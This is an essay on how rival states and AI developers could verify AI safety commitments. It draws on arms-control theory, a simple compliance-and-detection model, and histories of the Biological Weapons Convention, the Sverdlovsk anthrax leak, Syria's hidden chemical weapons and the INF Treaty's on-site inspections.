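# Verifying AI Safety Commitments Between States and Developers That Do Not Share Norms

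## Norms, verification and enforcement: the terms and the basic problem

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety commitment is a stated promise by a state or company to do or refrain from something in order to reduce risk from AI. Governments and developers have promised to test their models, report incidents, keep humans in control of certain decisions and stop at agreed limits. Many of these promises are between rivals that have no common court and disagree about what counts as proper conduct. Whether such promises can hold is an old question in arms control, and most of the relevant theory comes from that field.

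Two rivals might agree that neither will release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) before testing it for dangerous abilities. Testing takes weeks, and fixing a problem it reveals may take months. Each side would prefer both to test rather than neither, but would benefit most from skipping the tests while the other waits. An outsider cannot easily tell a tested model from an untested one at release. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies this reasoning to Washington and Beijing. The United States gives up a strategic advantage if its laboratories slow down while Chinese ones continue, and Beijing has good reason to stop holding its developers back if it suspects secret American progress.

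Either side may believe the other's promise to test because it thinks its rival accepts testing as right and would do it unwatched, or because it can check for cheating and penalize it.

### The terms

A norm is a standard of conduct that a party follows because it accepts it as right or expected, and not only because someone is watching. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, say that this quality of "oughtness" separates norms from other rules. Because norms can't be observed directly, they look for the justifications parties give. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Similarly, a developer that publishes careful reasons for shortening its tests shows that it recognises a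 norm, even though it isn't following it. The method can therefore detect a norm but can't establish whether anyone will obey it.

Convergence is the process by which parties with different norms come to hold the same ones. The term also covers the expectation that they will, which matters because a government that counts on convergence may accept weak checks today.

Monitoring means gathering information about what a party does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party keeps its commitment. Photographing a building site by satellite is monitoring, while concluding that the building breaks a treaty is verification. Usage varies, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check AI agreements, treats monitoring as part of verification. It calls the party that shows its compliance the Prover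 and the party that checks it the Verifier. In a mutual agreement each side is both. Unilateral verification, by satellite or espionage, needs no help from the Prover, whereas cooperative verification does, for instance through inspections or shared devices. Sometimes a third party verifies compliance. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the organisation behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out both routine and special inspections itself.

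Enforcement is what others do to a party they find in breach, or what they do in advance to make a breach impossible.

Two parties can both sincerely want safe AI and still hold different norms, for example about what counts as harm. Wagman doubts that the United States and China will soon agree on privacy, surveillance, censorship or military use, and thinks a pact should cover only catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of systems that copy themselves. In the testing example, one side might check only whether a model helps with biological weapons, while the other also checks for forbidden political speech. Both would have tested, but the second could accuse the first of leaving out something that mattered.

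They may also disagree about who may inspect. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Reagan administration pursued space-based missile defence under the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet anti-missile systems. The administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department that conscientiously checked every proposed test against an intricate set of rules. The United States may well have kept its promise as it read the treaty, but the rules were secret, so the Soviet Union had no means of knowing. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

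One party may also regard secrecy itself as a sign of guilt, while another regards it as ordinary prudence. Open societies can take the second view too. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it modified them, although it had agreed not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how far a norm and a check can stand in for each other. It is an illustration only, and the numbers are invented. Let a party receive R if both sides comply, T if it cheats unseen, and P if the other side catches it. Let p be the chance of detection. Let n be what cheating costs the party because it holds the norm, whether or not anyone finds out: the unease of officials who believe in the rule, say, or the resignation of engineers who do. Cheating then yields, on average, (1 − p)T + pP − n. The party complies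 if R is at least as large, which rearranges to:

p ≥ (T − R − n) / (T − P)

With R fixed at 3, the required chance of detection comes out as follows.

| Gain from unseen cheating (T) | Payoff if caught (P) | Cost from holding the norm (n) | Detection needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 1 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 21 | −19 | 0 | 0.45 |

A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. A strongly held norm lowers it to 0.4, and a severe punishment lowers it almost as much without any norm.

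Negotiators who overestimate n will accept too little monitoring. If they assume their rival's n is 10, they will settle for monitoring that catches a breach four times in ten. If n is really 0, the rival gets 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 1 = 13 from cheating and only 3 from keeping its word, so the regime fails even if every inspector does the job as designed. The negotiators cannot observe n, and the rival has a strong incentive to overstate it.

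Getting P wrong is as bad. If the other side detects a breach and lets it pass, P rises towards T, and no amount of detection will deter a party that lacks the norm. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it goes on honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. That is a sceptic's generalisation, but the mechanism it relies on is sound. Wagman, who is far more hopeful about agreement, also wants cheating to be detectable enough and punished heavily enough that compliance is the better choice.

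### Are breaches a matter of choice?

The calculation assumes that a party which breaks its promise has decided to. Chayes and Chayes thought deliberate violation was the exception. They argue that no one can measure how well states comply in general. No available evidence could settle the dispute between lawyers, who often say that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time, and realists, who reply that states keep their word only while it suits them. Chayes and Chayes ask, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and defend it as the more useful one for people who want to improve compliance.

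Chayes and Chayes give several reasons for finding it plausible. Governments cannot constantly recalculate costs and benefits, so their bureaucracies follow the rule until something forces a review. States also help to write the treaties they sign, and often discover or revise their interests while doing so. Finally, officials feel obliged to comply. To show how strong this obligation is, Chayes and Chayes imagine a Soviet anti-missile system built with no ABM Treaty in place, which would have drawn a limited American response, and the same system built in violation of the treaty, which would have drawn broad hostility. But a state that only weighed consequences would also want to avoid that hostility, so the example supports P as much as n.

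When breaches do occur, they look for three causes other than defiance. One is that treaty language is often ambiguous. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to be on the periphery of the national territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where it was arguable whether they were still on the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the later radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside the nearest border. Another cause is time lags, because the social and economic changes that a regulatory treaty requires take time after it is signed.

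The remaining cause, lack of capacity, is the most relevant to AI. A state can keep a promise to stop its own atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent it must change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, regulators, money and technical judgement. A government that promises that no untested model will leave its territory must likewise change the behaviour of others, since private companies build most of the models, and it might break its promise without intending to.

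If breaches mostly arise in these ways, punishment is the wrong response. Chayes and Chayes and others who share their view, whom critics call the managerial school, instead recommend settling disputes, giving weak parties money and expertise, and making behaviour more transparent.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras in her district rehearse 75 per cent less than before but make no more mistakes than those in the next district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now play easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect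 to be broken, so a good compliance record may mean only that the treaties required little.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so the punishment for cheating must be heavier. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. Longer retaliation supports deeper cuts, but in this example even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

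Their historical evidence also supports this, though less clearly. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement largely froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, so both were easy to comply with. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and countries cheated on it far more. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons where the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Neither ambiguity nor incapacity could explain a warship well over its declared weight. In trade, enforcement has strengthened as rules have grown stricter. Under the old system an accused country could block a ruling against itself, whereas under the World Trade Organization blocking a ruling takes a unanimous vote.

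The strongest counterexamples to this argument are the arms treaties of the late Cold War, which made deep cuts without any provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it also excludes those treaties from any test of the argument. The central warning from Downs and colleagues still holds, and a perfect record of publishing safety policies would be very weak evidence that the same companies would stop training a profitable model.

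Both camps want more transparency, but for different reasons. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating by itself, because a party that expects to be caught expects to gain less. Downs and colleagues respond by asking, as the strategist Fred Iklé did in 1961, what happens after a violation is detected. They note that in the Washington treaty case, the United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of.

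### How far norms can grow

None of this explains where n comes from or whether it can rise. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle in which a norm emerges, spreads in a cascade, and is finally internalized, so that people take it for granted. The cascade often follows once a critical mass of actors has accepted the norm. Many international norms begin as domestic ones. Women's suffrage began as a demand within a handful of countries and became an international standard through the work of campaigners whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. Because these campaigners plan and bargain like anyone else, Finnemore and Sikkink reject the idea that norms and rational calculation are opposed.

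Finnemore and Sikkink's account of the norm life cycle gives several reasons not to assume that rivals will come to agree about AI. A norm may hold in one region but not worldwide. International norms work through domestic institutions, so states interpret and obey them differently. People also don't see the norms they promote as bad. Slaveholders, for example, believed that slavery was appropriate. Two governments can fully internalise opposite norms about the control of information.

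Internalisation may not be permanent either. García Iommi (2020), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, tests Finnemore and Sikkink's account against the prohibition of torture and argues that norms can regress because they become obsolete, change, or give way to others. So n could fall after an agreement is signed. If it does, a promise that rests on n alone, such as a bare affirmation of human control like the one the United States and China have exchanged over nuclear weapons, has nothing else to hold the parties to it.

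### The transparency–security trade-off

Enough monitoring would raise p until any breach was seen at once, so neither side would need to guess about n or trust the other. States have long known this, yet they still rarely limit their arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that proves compliance also reveals information an adversary could use. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

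Their model has two states. One may secretly invest in arms. The other watches it and can respond with a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. In each period the arming state pays k to invest and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. When the arming state stays closed to inspectors, τ depends on unilateral intelligence alone, and the states can make a deal on that basis only if:

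δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here δ discounts the future, and S is the surplus that both sides save by avoiding arms and conflict. W is what the arming state can expect from a conflict once it has its new weapons, and V is what it receives if the deal collapses. The left side is the reward that the watching state can withdraw, weighted by the chance that it learns of the cheating, either because it detects the attempt or because the weapons appear. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The inequality resembles the simpler one above, except that Coe and Vaynman include no term for norms, so their states comply only because they would not gain by cheating.

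If intelligence alone falls short, the arming state can raise τ by opening itself to inspection. It must be open enough that cheating is no longer worthwhile, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But its openness must stay below the level at which the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement. A deal is possible only if the first level does not exceed the second. When inspection reveals nothing the watching state could exploit, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, even with imperfect monitoring. In their account, fear of cheating prevents agreement only when the inspection needed to address it would leave the arming state too exposed.

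How dangerous inspection is depends on what the parties limit and who they are. Plants that produce fissile material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without roaming through military bases. Turning that material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many bases, so a ban on it would require far more intrusive visits. Inspection would also reveal far more about a state that hides its economy, military weaknesses and internal quarrels than about one with a free press whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms.

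Iraq is the starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, which Washington was trying to do. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but given Iraq's record of concealment, they did not find this surprising and presumed that the programmes went on. The 2003 invasion followed. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared Germany. The powers managed to limit only the largest warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

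These three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, and Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. The documents they cite show that policymakers worried about the trade-off, but the size of its share is harder to establish because other obstacles were present at the same time. Earlier scholars considered domestic politics the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out inspections that would satisfy them. Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), where, according to New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. Hostility does not rule out agreements either, since contributors to War on the Rocks find that states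 have reached them in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

The trade-off looks severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman observe that warships are easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. A frontier model is software, and the same model may serve a hospital and an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and that states do not want to give up the civilian benefits. Satellites can find a data centre, but Harack and colleagues judge that unilateral methods cannot reliably reveal what its computers are doing. The Verifier therefore needs the Prover's cooperation, but the Prover may keep military plans, trade secrets and citizens' data on the same machines.

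In the earlier illustration, if the Prover will tolerate inspection only up to p = 0.7, a party with T = 21 and no norm, which needs 0.9, will cheat, while a party with n = 10, which needs only 0.4, will comply. When p is between 0.4 and 0.9, compliance depends on a norm that the Verifier cannot see. Negotiators can narrow the gap between the inspection needed and the inspection tolerated by penalizing breaches more heavily, by promising less, or by raising the ceiling. As a cheap first step toward raising the ceiling, Harack and colleagues suggest building AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, but they place more hope in technical schemes that would let a Verifier check a computation without seeing the data.

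## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closer than any other arms control agreement to resting on a norm alone. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the weapons and equipment to deliver them. The convention took effect in March 1975, and members that held such weapons had nine months to destroy them or divert them to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use in war.

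Whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, although the bacteria, the fermenters and much of the skill are the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the treaty does not define the items it prohibits. An inspector would therefore have to judge intentions as well as count equipment.

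The negotiators left inspection out partly because the United States did not think it was giving up much. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle, and nuclear weapons could deter anyone else from using them. In the earlier calculation's terms, Washington put T barely above R, and a party with so little to gain from cheating needs almost no monitoring. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but the two superpowers dropped this from the text they agreed in 1971.

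The convention has a complaints procedure instead of inspections. Under Article V, members consult each other about problems. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", according to the treaty text reproduced by the National Academies. Every member must cooperate with any investigation that the Council starts. The accuser thus needs evidence before an investigation can gather it, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the investigation. *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), published by The Trench, adds that members have never elaborated on the article's references to the Council. Nobody had used Article VI by the time of the first two review conferences, according to a United Nations (2004) background paper. Russia became the first to do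 so in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an inquiry, and the proposal failed.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official documents. Before the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, date the programme from 1973 to 1991 and put its staff at more than 50,000. It produced enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some of it meant for intercontinental missiles. The Soviet armed forces also had their own biological laboratories, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow.

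In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. The biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues who attended found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

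*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the epidemic without hospital records, which local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated. The researchers relied on a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, along with gravestones, interviews with relatives and notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors. The official account had given nearly the right death toll but the wrong cause.

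The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. To find the source, the team mapped where patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. It knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, including survivors, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern city limit. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of Monday 2 April, but fewer than 2 per cent of weather readings from the rest of the month showed such a wind. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended reserve training that began that Monday at a neighbouring army base.

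Meselson and colleagues estimate that the spores released weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. Satellites, which the superpowers used to count missile launchers, would not help verify a ban on a weapon of this kind. The study also could not establish what Compound 19 had been doing. Officials there said they had been improving a vaccine, which the treaty allows. Thirteen years after the outbreak, a careful investigation with access to the city could prove that the Soviet government had given a false explanation, but not that it had breached the treaty.

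The proof of a weapons programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, formerly first deputy chief of Biopreparat, went to the United States in 1992. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers at Compound 19 had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. President Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee soon cast doubt on the statement.

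### Attempts to add inspection

Pasechnik's information led Britain and the United States to press Moscow for access. In January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat institutes, where they saw aerosol test chambers and production capacity that their hosts could not convincingly explain. Soviet experts toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was among them, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme until this visit persuaded him otherwise. Even a short inspection could therefore help show whether a suspicion was justified.

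In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States set up a regular system for such visits, which became known as the trilateral process. Russia said that it had ended its offensive work, and the three governments agreed to open non-military biological sites to visits and to work out rules for military ones. Western teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in Britain and the United States, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The process then stalled because Russia would not open its military laboratories on terms that the other two accepted, and the talks lapsed in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors had still not entered Compound 19 when PBS Frontline reported on the leak.

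Meanwhile, the convention's members tried to add inspection to the treaty itself. In 1991 they appointed a group of experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures, and from 1995 a successor, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated a protocol. By 2001 its chairman had produced a full draft. Under it, members would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, a new international body would visit some of them at random, and a member could request an investigation of a suspected breach.

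The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Wasil and colleagues quote the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, as arguing that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". He also objected that visits would put American biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. These objections reflect both sides of the transparency–security trade-off.

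European governments and many arms control specialists defended the draft. They said no one had promised that it would catch every violation, but that declarations, visits and national intelligence together would make cheating harder and more expensive. A country that hid a plant would also risk having its false declaration exposed. On secrecy, they pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a site cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection. They also complained that American negotiators had argued for narrower visits and then criticized the draft as weak.

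Mahley's point about undeclared sites is hard to answer for a small, well-hidden programme, but weaker for one like the Soviet programme, whose large institutes would have been difficult to leave off a list of relevant facilities. The protocol would probably have done more to prevent another Biopreparat than to find a single concealed laboratory. Rejecting it left members without a routine way to check for either kind of programme.

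Members have not resumed negotiations on that draft. Since 1987 they have filed annual reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but no one carries out inspections to confirm them. A working group has been considering ways to strengthen the convention, including measures on compliance and verification, and held its penultimate session in August 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments but continued disagreement about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference. Even if it agrees on a recommendation about verification, members would still have to adopt it and carry it out.

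### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what inspection might have added. Members declare their stocks and relevant plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them routinely. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, although the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

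Syria was a severe test of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 2013 under Western pressure after a sarin attack in Ghouta had killed an estimated 1,400 people. An international operation then removed 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. OPCW (2026) records that inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention has never produced a comparable disarmament operation.

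But President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. It used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the OPCW had been unable to confirm the government's declaration since receiving it in 2014. OPCW investigators also concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The inspectors had established that Syria was cheating, although they had not found the hidden weapons.

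The response was slow and mild. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and the United States carried out air strikes after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member. Asharq Al-Awsat gives the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and lists Russia, China and Iran among the opponents. Verification had raised p, but the payoff from getting caught, P, remained high enough for Assad to continue.

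The hidden stock was discovered only after Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government helped the inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW confirmed the discovery of more than 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) calls the original declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW also suspects about 100 sites that Assad did not declare. In July its council restored Syria's voting rights to reward the new government's cooperation (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By the end of August, 42 munitions were gone.

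Inspection works even less well when the suspect is a powerful state. Britain accuses Russia of repeatedly using nerve agents, and of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office warns in its *National Statement* to the OPCW's 113th Executive Council that the norm against chemical weapons will erode if such violations go unchallenged.

### Did the biological norm restrain anyone?

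Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect Biopreparat to the lack of robust verification and the reliance on self-reporting. The history largely supports them, since a few visits in 1991 revealed more than the treaty's procedures had in 16 years. But the United States had suspected a violation since 1980 and never took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspectors could have supplied better evidence, but the Soviet Union could still have used its veto. Soviet leaders also began expanding their programme almost as soon as they had signed, so there is little sign that they ever accepted the norm, and it is misleading to say that it decayed because nobody checked compliance.

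The convention had 187 members by 2024, and few have faced a credible accusation of building biological weapons, though South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a party. Defenders of the convention can cite this record, since many other members have the laboratories and scientists to build such weapons. But Downs and colleagues' objection to treaties in general applies here too, because states that never wanted biological weapons would have gone without them anyway. The United States, for example, had given up its own before the convention existed. The members' restraint is consistent with a strong norm, but also with a small T.

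The evidence that states recognise the norm is stronger than the evidence that they obey it. The Soviet government never claimed a right to biological weapons. It falsely blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this need for an excuse is evidence of the norm, although fear of the American reaction would also explain it. The norm may have kept biological weapons out of open military planning, where other states would have felt obliged to match them. But it did not stop a government that saw a large advantage in having them and expected to keep them secret.

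Wasil and colleagues apply this history to AI because AI also has both civilian and military uses. They conclude that an international agreement would need strong verification, perhaps including on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. They also expect the dispute over commercial secrets to return, since a government may have good reason to protect a dangerous model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or the details of its algorithms. They suggest that how much intrusion governments will tolerate will depend on how dangerous those governments think the technology is.

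## From the INF Treaty to New START: inspection between adversaries

While Biopreparat was still running its secret weapons programme, the Soviet government let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. Moscow dropped its old objection to foreign inspectors under Mikhail Gorbachev, and for most of the next thirty years the two powers checked each other's nuclear forces on site. Earlier treaties had relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2019) describes how the two governments later added data exchanges, on-site inspections and standing bodies where they could argue about problems.

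### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it remained unratified in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure explosions. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that remote instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test was over the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The Soviet Union preferred seismic readings, while the United States insisted on CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the blast. The method requires the verifying country to bring people and equipment to its rival's test site.

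The two governments settled the argument by trying the methods out. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts how weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987 and planned two nuclear explosions that both sides would measure. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Soviets let the Americans drill a hole at Semipalatinsk with an American rig and to American specifications. The Nevada test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the instruments.

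On the day of the second explosion, the White House declared that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). This was the judgment of a government that had wanted CORRTEX all along, but the two sides later agreed on verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990.

Some of the scientists thought the meetings mattered more than the instruments. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. These contacts may well have helped later cooperation, but before the scientists met, both governments had already decided that they wanted a solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rivals can resolve a technical dispute through a joint trial than that one can make them want an agreement.

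### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because, once the destruction is over, finding a single banned missile proves a breach.

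Each government began by giving the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked the lists on site in the summer of 1988, and the governments updated them every six months. After the first inspections, each government could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

*INF Short-Notice Inspections*, part of a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains how these visits worked. The United States would tell Moscow that a team was coming, but not where it wanted to go. Ten inspectors arrived with scales, measuring tapes, a rod and a camera. The team chief declared the name and coordinates of the site only after they arrived. It could be any of 72 missile bases and support facilities in the western Soviet Union. The hosts had nine hours to get the team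 there, so they kept aircraft ready.

The inspectors then had 24 hours to compare the site with the Soviet declaration. They could look into buildings, containers and vehicles large enough to hold a banned item, but had no general right to search the base. At the end, the team leader gave the hosts a written report of what the team had seen and measured, and the hosts could attach comments. Their government, not the inspectors, judged compliance, and it could combine the report with satellite pictures and other intelligence.

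Missile factories were exempt from these visits. This was a particular problem at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, where the factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, inspectors had to check the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25.

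The INF Treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile, and image its contents, but they could not enter the plant. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have it opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

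The eight openings alone would have made large-scale cheating risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant ships 80 canisters a year and inspectors open eight at random. If the plant hides one banned missile, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Their chance of finding at least one rises to 67 per cent if the plant hides ten and 91 per cent if it hides twenty. A few hidden missiles would have made little military difference, so the check was most likely to catch the violations that were large enough to matter.

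The arrangement also limited what the inspectors could learn. They could check what left the factory but not see how the Soviet Union built missiles. Votkinsk was a closed city, and the Americans lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres. They had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave it, were often refused, and always had an escort.

The two sides quarrelled over the inspection equipment at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. CargoScan, the American X-ray system, was ready in early 1990, but Soviet officials raised concerns about its safety, its operating procedures and the storage of its tapes. FAS records that on 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant and Soviet officials refused to let it be scanned. The Americans watched it until 9 March, when the Soviet officials announced that it would leave, and the inspectors had its canister opened and looked inside. Two more missiles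 left that day after only a manual inspection. The US Secretary of State protested to his Soviet counterpart, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk for five days, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

This episode fits Chayes and Chayes's view that disputes often come from unclear rules and that talking can resolve them. It helped that the inspectors had another way to check the first railcar and that both governments still wanted the treaty.

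### Counting strategic weapons

The two countries signed START I in 1991. Its negotiators had followed the INF inspections closely, and the treaty applied that experience to missiles and bombers that could strike the other country's homeland. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads rather than banning them, so inspectors had to count the weapons and tell one type from another.

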